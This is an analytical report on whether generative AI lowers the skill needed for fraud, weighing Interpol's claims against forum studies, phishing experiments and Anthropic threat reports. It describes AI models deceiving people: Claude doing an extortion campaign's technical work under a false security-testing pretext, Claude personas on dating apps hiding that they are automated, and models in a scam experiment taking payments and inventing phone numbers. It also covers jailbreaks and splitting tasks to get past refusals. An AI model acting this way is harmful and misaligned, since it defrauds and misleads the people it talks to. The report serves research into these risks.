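Criminals also sell chatbots, often called dark language models, that supposedly refuse nothing. WormGPT, the best known of the early ones, appeared in 2023. Its seller promoted it as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT for writing scam emails and malware. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021. Group-IB now describes such early products as rudimentary and short-lived.

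Sellers can offer one of these without building a model. Some put their own interface on a mainstream chatbot and use a jailbreak to get around its guardrails. Others start with an open model, which anyone can download, and use a version without guardrails. If the model runs on the seller's own computers, the company that developed it can't see criminals' requests or close their accounts, though the criminals have to trust the seller instead.

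It is hard to check what a dark model contains. Group-IB found one, Nytheon AI, for sale on Telegram in April 2025. Its sellers claimed that it combined open models such as DeepSeek-V3, Mistral and Llama 3, and had 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. DeepSeek-V3 alone has 671 billion, so Nytheon AI can't contain all of it. Group-IB confirmed that the product worked and had no ethical restrictions, but that doesn't confirm the sellers' account of how they made it. The company calls dark models "proprietary" and "custom-built", although the sellers described this one as a mixture of other people's models.

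In its white paper, Group-IB estimates that at least three active sellers "likely" have more than 1,000 customers between them. The press release omits "likely". Even if the estimate is right, the three may have fewer customers than LabHost had alone.

Group-IB also reports that forum threads with AI terms in their titles increased by 371 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Most of the growth came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the number of threads fell from 26,134 in 2024 to 23,621 in 2025. These counts measure interest in AI rather than use of it. Hughes and colleagues, who also studied criminal forums, found that most users adopt mainstream products and that the importance of dark models is overstated.

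Criminals who prefer a mainstream chatbot can buy jailbreak instructions for about USD 30, though these may not work for long, or at all. Group-IB notes that criminals tried widely shared jailbreaks on Google's Gemini and mostly failed.

### Sextortion and fake kidnappings

Sextortion used to require a real explicit image, which the criminal had to steal or persuade the victim to send. Generative AI can produce a fake one from ordinary photos, so Interpol regards anyone with pictures online as a potential victim. The victim knows the image is fake, but may still pay out of fear that relatives or colleagues will believe it. Interpol wrote in October 2026 that deepfake crime, once mainly a threat to public figures, increasingly targets private citizens.

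Countries in every region have told Interpol of recent sextortion cases involving AI-made images. In North America, criminals have threatened boys aged 14 to 17 with such images. Trafficked workers in scam centres have reported that they start with an investment script and have orders to try sextortion if it fails. Interpol finds that sextortion has become a planned part of the fraud in African scam centres.

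Interpol thinks AI probably caused the recent surge by making the crime easier and more effective. But it doesn't say how many cases involve fake images, and it also describes scam centres that obtain real ones. One of the studies it cites on sextortion within romance fraud dates from May 2022, before image generators were widely available, so criminals were already combining the two crimes. AI removed the need to obtain a real image first.

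Fake kidnappings are also older than generative AI. The criminal tells a family that a relative is in danger and demands a ransom before anyone can check. Over the past two years, Interpol has seen more cases in which criminals send AI-made images or videos of the supposed hostage. Previously, a caller could fake proof only by having an accomplice cry or scream.

Group-IB describes an American case involving a voice instead of an image. A mother heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and pleading for help, while a man demanded USD 1 million and later USD 50,000 in cash. The police established that the daughter was safe. Group-IB says the criminals had cloned her voice but doesn't explain how anyone confirmed this. A frightened parent could mistake another girl's crying for her own child's.

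## Can AI run a whole scam without a person?

Interpol claims that AI agents "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes", and the steps it lists include breaking into computer systems, picking out valuable data and calculating a ransom. Few frauds work like this. A criminal who sells fake investments, for example, doesn't need to break into the victim's computer or demand a ransom.

The list very closely matches one case of data theft and extortion in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Interpol's only source for the passage.

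### The extortion case

The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which can write software and run commands on a computer. Anthropic thinks the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of using ransomware.

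Claude did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal get into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines and threats to suit each victim. The notes demanded between USD 75,000 and USD 500,000 in bitcoin, although Anthropic writes that demands occasionally went higher.

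The person chose the crime and set its goals. They wrote Claude a file of standing instructions, which described their preferred methods and falsely claimed that they were testing the networks' security with permission. In Anthropic's simulated example of a session, the criminal also supplies access details and tells Claude to move on to the next victim after finishing with one. Claude still had a good deal of freedom. According to Anthropic, it decided how best to enter a network and which data to take.

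The case is good evidence that one person with an AI agent can attack many organisations in a short time. It is weaker evidence that an agent can run a crime from start to finish, because a person started this one, directed it and would have had to collect the ransom. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

It also wasn't a consumer scam. The organisations knew they were dealing with a criminal who had their data, so Claude did not have to win anyone's trust. The main deception was the story about security testing that the criminal told Claude.

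People kept a similar role in later cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. In one theft, by a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of the operations used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases are a poor guide to the limits of what agents could do by late 2026.

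### Finding targets and making contact

In a scam against consumers, the criminal has to find targets, contact them, persuade them, take the payment and launder the money. Researchers have tested the first two stages mainly with spear phishing, phishing messages tailored to particular people. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, criminals used to reserve spear phishing mostly for targets such as finance directors because researching each person cost too much.

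*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a tool that collected what it could find about a person online, wrote and sent an email, and then assessed how well its approach had worked. The results also appear in a later journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups.

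| Who wrote the emails | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person's help | 56% |

The tool's profile of the target was accurate in 88 per cent of cases. Each group had about 25 people, so a single click changes the rate by around four percentage points. The study is therefore too small to show which of the last three methods works best, but the gap between them and the control group is too large to be explained by the small group sizes.

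A much bigger experiment supports the same conclusion. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) identifies them as employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The researchers started with only email addresses. Their software entered each address into search engines, gathered public information about the person's job and interests, and used it to write a message. People clicked on the personalised messages nearly three times as often as on generic ones.

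Each message cost about three US cents, according to Phishing Tackle, so writing to all 7,700 people would cost about USD 230. University employees often have public staff pages, though, so the method may work less well on people with less information online.

Personalisation seems to matter at least as much as fluent writing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as realistic and found them less suspicious than samples of real phishing. They were more suspicious of the less personal AI emails. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Participants might have reacted differently to the same emails in their own inboxes.

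AI can also imitate the tone of an organisation's own messages. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to be internal worked as well as ones written by communications professionals.

Older people are a common target of fraud, but the one trial that focused on them is harder to interpret. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11 per cent) clicked on a link. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

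In all of these trials, a victim who clicked would not have lost anything without also entering a password or card number.

Criminals have automated parts of these stages too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited and ranked their interests, which would help a criminal decide whom to target and how.

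Anthropic found that by 2026 a Russian espionage group was using AI agents to research and register web addresses, set up servers for phishing emails, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. The group wanted government and military secrets, not money, but a fraudster could use much of the same routine.

Romance baiting has been slower to change. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam-centre insiders about AI, and fewer than 35 per cent described tests of automation, such as using a model to write many versions of a "wrong number" message.

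Accounts are another difficulty, since the operators often paid USD 70 to 100 for an identity to set up a social media or dating profile. That is more than 2,000 times the cost of one of Czybik's messages, so the cost of reaching a person may depend more on how long an account lasts than on who writes the text.

### Ten models play the seller

Persuasion usually takes the most human labour in a scam, and researchers have automated some of it with voice agents. In 2024, Fang, Bowman and Kang built agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. In 2025, Badhe showed that an agent could conduct a whole scam call, and avoided the model's refusals by splitting the task into parts that looked harmless.

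In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked whether ordinary commercial models would agree to run a scam at all. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, chose a fraud common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers a free item but asks for a delivery fee in advance, and the item never arrives.

Ten models played the seller of some patio furniture. Their instructions did not contain the word "scam" or any jailbreak. They told the model to discourage the buyer from collecting the furniture and to get a payment of USD 70, or USD 35 at once and the rest on delivery. The same model also played the buyer, in one of four roles:

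- The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money.
- The "progressive" buyer also wanted delivery within a day or two and terms that did not keep changing.
- The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance, but would accept a reassurance such as a split payment.
- The guarded buyer wanted a sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again, such as a full name or phone number.

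Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, for a total of 1,200. The buyer paid in advance in 737, or 61 per cent. In the rest, the seller refused the task, warned the buyer, agreed to payment on delivery or failed to persuade the buyer.

Squire counts a conversation as "played" unless the model refused or broke character to warn the buyer. The guarded buyer paid in 21 per cent of played conversations, while the other three buyers paid in 87 to 92 per cent. Half of the successful scams took three turns or fewer.

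| Model | Conversations played, out of 120 | Buyer paid | Guarded buyer paid, out of 30 | Maximum cost per payment, in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 119 | 104 | 15 | 0.1 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 120 | 102 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 107 | 99 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Nvidia) | 120 | 92 | 3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 120 | 90 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 120 | 89 | 1 | 0.4 |
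| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 120 | 78 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 65 | 58 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 113 | 25 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only Grok refused every time. Muse often dropped the role and warned the buyer. Opus usually stayed in the role but let the buyer pay on delivery, which removes the fraud. GPT and Sonnet did the same for nearly every guarded buyer, but took money from most of the others. Kimi did best against the guarded buyer because it invented an identity. It made up a phone number in 16 of those conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

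Some models took the money even after recognizing that the offer might be a scam. In 472 conversations, the seller treated the offer as a possible scam in its messages or written reasoning, and in 133 of these the buyer still paid. In one of them, Sonnet reasoned that the sale was legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, although the furniture did not exist.

Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most USD 18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each of the 737 payments. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the smaller advance, USD 35. A real fraudster would pay only for the seller's side. At these prices, a fraudster could profit even if only a very small share of real buyers paid.

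We can't tell from the experiment how large that share would be. Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met their conditions, so the high rates among the first three types are not very surprising. Even the guarded buyer was told that a phone number would help change its mind. The buyers were also told that they were in a simulation, though the sellers' instructions did not mention one.

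A high score is also hard to interpret when the same model plays both sides, because it could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Models can also be gullible in ways that people are not. In one conversation, Muse as the seller wrote that the offer looked like a scam. Muse as the buyer rejected the warning as an attempt to override its instructions, and paid.

Squire tested only the conversation. The experiment did not involve creating a marketplace account, keeping the listing online, opening a payment account or moving the money. It also covered only one scam, in one city and one language.

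### A week of messages with real people

Romance baiting takes far longer than selling a patio set, and its victims are harder to imitate with a chatbot, so Gressel and colleagues tested an AI partner on people. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

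Instant replies in long, perfect paragraphs would have revealed that a chatbot was writing, so the researchers built software around two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The software delayed replies, added typing errors and split long answers into several messages. It also summarised each day's conversation for later use, and restarted the chat after a long silence if the moment seemed right.

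On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Some had suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them changed their minds. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, people accepted its apology for being forgetful.

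The result is impressive for models that are now old, but the comparison with humans is not entirely fair. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful. Participants had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the AI did not have to get a stranger to reply, which is difficult.

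The study therefore gives good reason to think that AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but it provides less evidence on whether AI would do better than a scam-centre worker with months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

### The dating-app network

Criminals first used AI in romance scams mostly as a writing assistant. In 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that had more than 10,000 monthly users and produced messages and images for romance scams. The users still had to talk to the victims. One user, for example, asked the bot to write a compliment.

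In a case from April 2026, the AI talked to the victims itself. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated.

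About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to make the apps seem genuine. If a user asked an AI persona for a live call, it had to change the subject, and the software sometimes showed a prerecorded video instead. A second AI model helped the real people by suggesting three replies, and they tapped one.

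This case is much closer to an automated scam than the extortion case was. Claude won people's trust and kept them talking, apparently without a person approving each message. Users paid the studio for the conversation itself. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users had to buy coins to get more. Anthropic does not say how much they spent. It mentions no fake investment, so this wasn't romance baiting.

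AI suited this arrangement well because it only had to keep each conversation going, and a persona's mistake probably lost the studio just a few coin purchases. In romance baiting, one clumsy answer about a large transfer can waste weeks of work.

It also suggests that cost, which scam-centre insiders had named as the main obstacle to automation, may now matter less. The studio found it worthwhile to run millions of messages through a commercial model. But it bought access through resellers, so it may not have paid the normal price.

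People still designed and managed the business. The developers used Claude to write software, but people decided how the apps would charge users, recruited the human workers and arranged access to several AI companies' models. The studio also got the apps past Apple's and Google's reviewers, partly by showing them a different version from the one users saw.

### Taking the payment

None of these experiments tested whether a real person would send money to an AI, partly because researchers cannot ethically steal from people to see whether a scam works. Squire's buyers were AI models, and Gressel's participants only installed an app. Payment determines whether a scam succeeds, but it is the stage with the least laboratory evidence.

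Victims make some payments with very little persuasion. Phishing pages collect card details automatically, and the dating apps took payments the same way. In both cases, the amounts can be small and the victim thinks the purchase is routine.

Senior staff in scam centres handle large transfers, which require them to notice hesitation, answer objections and improvise. The operators don't want to risk losing a victim at that point after weeks of preparation.

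That explains why they keep people in charge, but it does not prove that AI would fail. The models in Squire's experiment also answered objections and changed their terms, at least with simulated buyers and small sums. An operator with enough victims might accept a lower success rate to save on labour. The interviews ended in 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expected the earlier stages to become fully automated while people kept the last one.

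### Moving the money

Laundering is the stage of a scam with the least evidence of automation. None of the experiments included it, and Interpol describes fraud networks that work with specialised launderers rather than AI agents.

AI has helped criminals with some of the work that supports scams. In 2025, Anthropic identified a Spanish-speaking criminal who used Claude Code to maintain an invite-only service for checking and reselling stolen cards. The software switched between three card-checking services if one failed, and spaced out its requests to avoid attention. Anthropic also found a seller of synthetic identities who had built parts of the business with Claude. Such identities could help a launderer open accounts, but Anthropic doesn't describe an AI agent that opened the accounts and moved stolen money through them.

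Software can already transfer cryptocurrency between wallets without a person, so an agent presumably could too. Moving money into or out of the banking system is harder, because the launderer needs money mules and often someone to answer the bank's questions. An agent might be able to recruit mules by message, much as it contacts victims, but neither Interpol nor Anthropic reports a case of this.

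## Does generative AI lower the skill needed for fraud?

Whether generative AI lowers the skill needed for fraud depends on which skill a beginner lacks and whether someone was already selling a substitute for it. A chatbot can help a person who writes poor English, while a person who can't code can rent a phishing kit. Neither is much use to someone who has no safe way to receive stolen money. Interpol does not separate the effects of AI and fraud services.

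### The parts of skill

Six abilities matter in most frauds, though few fraudsters have all of them.

| Ability | What beginners could already buy or copy | What generative AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Phishing kits, fake trading platforms, ready-made scripts | Pages and programs that no seller stocks |
| Language | Templates, hired translators | Fluent messages and replies in many languages |
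| Persuasion | Scripts, trained callers | Answers that suit the victim, cloned voices, swapped faces |
| Organisation | Marketplaces, hired teams | Help with planning and customer messages |
| Evading detection | New fake websites, farms of mobile phones | Messages varied enough to pass filters, faces for identity checks |
| Moving money | Launderers, money mules | Little so far, apart from false identities for opening accounts |

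AI probably helps fraudsters most with language. A template can open a conversation, but a chatbot can also reply within seconds when a victim asks an unexpected question in Portuguese, and the fraudster doesn't have to pay or trust a translator. The scam-centre insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT mainly for this kind of work.

Persuasion depends partly on language, but someone who writes perfect English may still not know what to say to a lonely stranger. The sellers of the Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers advertised it as having "high EQ", or emotional intelligence, according to the trade publication Digital Health Insights. The advertisement is evidence that scammers want this help, but not that the bot's messages worked better than a person's.

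Hughes and colleagues call coding a fairly marginal skill in the cybercrime economy, because most offenders use code that others have written. They think a criminal service's success depends more on administration, logistics and business sense. Moving money depends heavily on contacts, which a chatbot can't provide.

AI could thus remove one obstacle completely and leave the whole fraud almost as hard as before.

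### What anti-fraud specialists report

Some professionals who deal with scams agree with Interpol. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes five workshops held at Google offices between March 2024 and January 2025. The 43 participants were specialists in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from abuse online. One workshop dealt with scams, and the others with child safety, elections, harassment and violent extremism.

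One scam specialist said scamming had become easier and cheaper, and "you don't need that much skill". Another expected people who had never committed fraud to try it because it was so easy. The participants compared AI with the software toolkits that had already brought more people into scams, so they did not see the change as entirely new.

Several of their examples are about how much one offender can do. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few people could now use a dashboard to supervise chatbots writing to many more. The scam specialists also thought organised crime was running a growing share of the business. This is a different trend from an influx of beginners, though it doesn't rule one out.

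These specialists know scams well, but they can't tell from a well-written message whether its sender is a novice or an experienced fraudster using a new tool. Kelley and colleagues give no count of new offenders. Before discussing attackers, participants filled in cards about their experiences with generative AI and heard a presentation on it, and the researchers acknowledge that the design may have influenced the answers. The last workshop took place almost two years ago, so the specialists were partly predicting developments that may since have happened.

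### Offenders who relied on AI

Anthropic described more concrete cases in August 2025. In one, a seller in the United Kingdom used Claude to develop ransomware and had offered it on criminal forums since at least January 2025, in packages costing USD 400 to 1,200. Anthropic judged the malware capable but said the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude.

The case is unusual because the unskilled person was the supplier. LabHost's customers could manage without technical knowledge, but someone with that knowledge had to build the service. If people without it can now make such products, there may be more suppliers and lower prices. However, Anthropic does not say how many copies the seller sold, and ransomware is extortion, not fraud.

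North Korean workers who use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies come closer to fraud. The regime used to train such workers for years at elite universities. According to Anthropic, people who can't write basic code or professional English now pass interviews and keep engineering jobs with Claude's help. About 61 per cent of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 per cent was other programming, 10 per cent was interview preparation and 3 per cent was server work. In Anthropic's simulated examples of their requests, a worker asks how to use Outlook and what a smiling emoticon means.

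This is the best evidence that AI can replace skill in a fraud, because no kit could have done what it did here. A phishing page can be the same for every victim, but an employee gets new tasks each day and has to discuss them with colleagues. However, the workers belonged to a state programme and did not have to organise the scheme alone. Anthropic also inferred their lack of skill from what they asked Claude. That inference is weaker because many competent programmers let Claude write their code, though the workers' basic questions make it more convincing.

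AI mainly saved time for another user described in the same publication, a skilled Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows. The developer relied heavily on Claude to write malware, and samples reached VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code.

Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that technical skill has become less important in hacking. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. Orchestration presumably means coordinating AI and other tools through a whole attack, which people also have to learn. The trade publication CyberScoop reported a similar conclusion from Anthropic's September 2026 findings, that AI had removed state-sponsored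 hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

Anthropic caught all of these cases. Beginners may be easier to catch because they have to ask Claude for everything, while people who tried to commit a crime with Claude and gave up may never have attracted attention. There is also no baseline from before AI. The cases prove that some unskilled people have used AI for crime, but not that unskilled offenders have become more common. Not every AI-assisted fraud involves unskilled offenders, either. The dating-app studio that Anthropic described in 2026 had its own developers.

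Police action against phishing services has produced evidence of unskilled customers at LabHost and of AI at the GXC Team, but not clearly of both in the same case. Outsider comes closest to showing both, because its sellers taught customers to have AI write web pages. This suggests the sellers expected some customers to need the help, but those customers could also have started with the kit's finished templates.

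### Nearly 100,000 forum threads

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of change in what offenders write to each other. They used a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. It covers hacking, stolen accounts, romance scams and schemes for making money with little effort.

The researchers searched for product names such as Claude and Gemini and for general terms such as "LLM", "AI" and "model". They kept the whole thread if even one post mentioned a term in passing, so many of the threads have little to do with AI. After they removed everything from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, 97,895 threads remained, running up to 10 December 2025.

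Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. They found the remaining 2,603 by asking a language model to look for discussions of coding or hacking with AI. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model labelled 106 threads as ones in which somebody said AI had helped them overcome a barrier. An accurate count would bear directly on Interpol's claim, but when the researchers checked, the model had almost always chosen the wrong label, so they did not use the number. About four in five of the threads it selected were relevant, but on their own they gave a misleading picture, because they were mostly about coding, while other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples.

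The people who benefited most from using chatbots to code already knew how to program. They reported that chatbots saved time on ordinary tasks, such as writing a script to download emails, often for legal jobs or hobbies. Users warned that people who couldn't program would struggle to spot a mistake or even explain to the chatbot what had gone wrong. Beginners did better with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums, which are for sale or, once they become less effective, free.

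Dark language models attracted a lot of interest, but most of it was speculation and requests for free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these models to learn or to make working tools. They cite a smaller study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, published in February 2026, which also found very little successful use. Part of the reason is social, because newcomers come to the forums for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot that teaches hacking doesn't offer.

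The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and analysed a sample of 575. The total grew by 77,395 in seven months, compared with 97,895 in the previous three years. Either discussion of AI rose steeply or the collection's coverage expanded.

In January 2026, forum users began using Claude widely for coding, as the software industry did. Beginners' complaints suggested that getting useful results still took considerable expertise. Other users said they had finished a project with AI but complained that they couldn't make money from it, so for them at least, writing the software was no longer the main problem.

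These results apply only partly to fraud. Malware has to run reliably and avoid security software, whereas a fake web page only has to look right for a few minutes. One forum user advised against relying on AI for code, except in scams where quality doesn't matter, and thought it could work for phishing. Hughes and colleagues write that their data offer "little direct insight" into fraud against companies and consumers, which they think more professional groups carry out elsewhere.

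They also treat the lack of new guides, tools and services on the forums as evidence that AI has not made beginners much more capable, because these did appear with earlier technologies. This argument is good when applied to hacking, where people gain status by demonstrating a new method, but weaker for scams. Someone who has found a profitable way to use ChatGPT has reason to keep quiet about it, and someone who only asks it to translate messages needs no special tool.

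### Bulk content and romance scams

Offenders adopted AI for work they already did in bulk. Forum users used it to generate articles for ad-funded websites, write e-books and run social media bots. Each page or book earns so little that the owner has to produce many, and some of these schemes bring in only a few hundred dollars a week. Users still edited the text and spaced out their posts so that search engines and social networks wouldn't penalise them.

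Scammers also made real use of AI in romance scams and related deceptions. Some forum users pose as someone else to sell sexual chats and pictures, a business that relied on ready-made photo sets and automation long before generative AI. They now use AI to talk to more customers at once, make conversations more convincing and pass identity checks. One seller described answering messages in a cloned voice, producing photos as proof of identity and occasionally making live deepfake video calls. AI clearly gave this person new abilities, but they had first earned money with simpler deepfakes, then spent it on a computer and software.

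Other users were less impressed, saying that a complicated question could expose a chatbot, that customers had grown suspicious of automated conversations, and that some potential victims now preferred AI companions. A few recommended charging more for conversations with a real person. If convincing messages become easy to produce, each one may be worth less, and lowering the skill needed could attract more people without a matching rise in how many make a living.

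### What guardrails do to the barrier

Guardrails can keep the skill needed for fraud higher because beginners are less able to get around them. Forum users found jailbreaks fairly easily at first. From late 2024 they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open models, on which an old jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change. These models were generally slower and less capable, and needed powerful hardware. By 2026 jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and one user shared a jailbreak that required specialist software.

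In a paper critical of the AI industry, Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale crime, even though they don't stop determined offenders. They suggest that researchers could judge guardrails by what criminals charge to get around them. In 2023, for example, a forum seller charged USD 1 for an AI-made nude picture of a real person. Few people would have paid if they could easily have made one themselves.

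The specialists whom Kelley and colleagues brought together disagreed, saying from experience that mainstream models were often easy to jailbreak with little technical skill. Part of the disagreement may be due to timing, since the workshops began in March 2024 and the complaints on the forums became widespread only after late 2024.

Guardrails also have a more basic weakness against fraud, because a request to translate a love letter or write to a buyer about a delivery fee doesn't look criminal the way a request for ransomware does. In Squire's experiment, nine of the ten commercial models played a dishonest seller at least some of the time without a jailbreak. Guardrails therefore probably do more to keep beginners out of hacking than out of scams.

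### AI at each stage of fraud on Dread

Dread is an English-language forum on the dark web where people discuss crime but don't trade directly. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 373,024 posts and comments made in nine of its communities from February 2018 to January 2026. They began with the main fraud community and found the others through its users' references to them. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 AI terms, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

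| Stage | What people discuss | Posts and comments | Containing an AI term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking and technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and card skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | False documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
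| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Sundriyal and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that AI "saturates" the communities where people build knowledge, meaning the first three stages. Even in the hacking community, only about one contribution in 96 contained an AI term. In data acquisition and technique, the share was lower than in identity forgery, where they describe AI activity as negligible.

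The figure of 1.04 per cent understates recent interest because it includes nearly five years of posts from before ChatGPT's release. All but 14 of the 682 matches in the hacking community came after the release. If half of that community's posts and comments also came after it, the share since then would be about 2 per cent, which is still far from saturation. The researchers note that posts about AI there attracted about as many comments as other posts, and take this as a sign that AI has become routine. It could also mean that hackers find AI no more interesting than other subjects.

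AI is nearly absent from the last two stages, with three matches in execution and five in extraction. At the average rate for all nine communities, there would have been about 19 in execution and 33 in extraction. The first match in execution dates from May 2024, and the first in extraction from February 2025. These results are consistent with AI having done little to help people move money.

But counting mentions can miss AI use, because somebody who wrote a scam email with ChatGPT had no need to say so on Dread, and the list of terms does not include the plain word "AI". Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low figures reflect a real limit, a delay or the way such people talk in semi-public places. The British ransomware seller whom Anthropic identified also advertised on Dread, but a count of AI terms would barely register one such seller, however much the seller had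 relied on Claude.

The study also found that 71.6 per cent of the 50,761 users contributed to only one stage, which the researchers interpret as specialisation. Specialisation would fit a market where people buy the skills they lack. However, users who contributed to fewer than three stages typically wrote just two posts or comments and were active for less than a day, so many may have asked a question and left.

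Only 89 accounts took part in all three later stages and at least one earlier one, and they had typically been active for more than two years. If posts reflect what people can do, very few people on Dread know the whole process, and learning it takes time.

### More fraudsters, or more from each one?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that AI lets existing offenders do more. Experienced programmers on the forums report saving time, scam-centre workers use chatbots every day, and the Russian-speaking developer produced malware faster, but none of them needed AI to become an offender.

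There is also a good case that most of the drop in the technical skill needed for fraud came before AI, through services such as LabHost. The case is weaker for language and persuasion. A kit could supply a first message, but no earlier product could cheaply hold an open-ended conversation in a language the fraudster didn't speak.

The claim that more people can now start committing fraud is plausible for the same reason, particularly for scams that depend on long written conversations. The North Korean workers are the best example, but they had a state's support. The specialists at Google's workshops believed that beginners were taking up fraud, and Interpol believes it too, but neither has published a count. Hughes and colleagues mention a study by Luu and Samuel that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before. A simple before-and-after comparison can't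 show whether AI caused the increase, or whether it came from new offenders or busier ones.

The two main kinds of evidence also leave out different people. Evidence from open forums misses invitation-only groups and organised crime, including the scam centres where the use of AI is best documented. Police and AI companies see only the offenders they catch, who may be unusually careless or harmful. Both would probably miss someone who has never visited a criminal forum and asks an ordinary chatbot to help deceive an acquaintance, which is the kind of beginner Interpol's claim implies.

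The lack of forum evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI had transformed technical cybercrime for beginners by mid-2026, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI has made it easier for fraudsters to write and talk convincingly.

### Data that could decide the question

Police could help test Interpol's claim by recording what skills offenders had before their first fraud. Seized phones and computers often contain messages, purchases and chatbot histories. The claim would have direct support if the share of first-time offenders without technical or language skills had risen since 2022, and their devices showed that they used AI to do the work they couldn't. Investigators would need to compare these offenders with those from before 2022, and to include local cases as well as large international ones.

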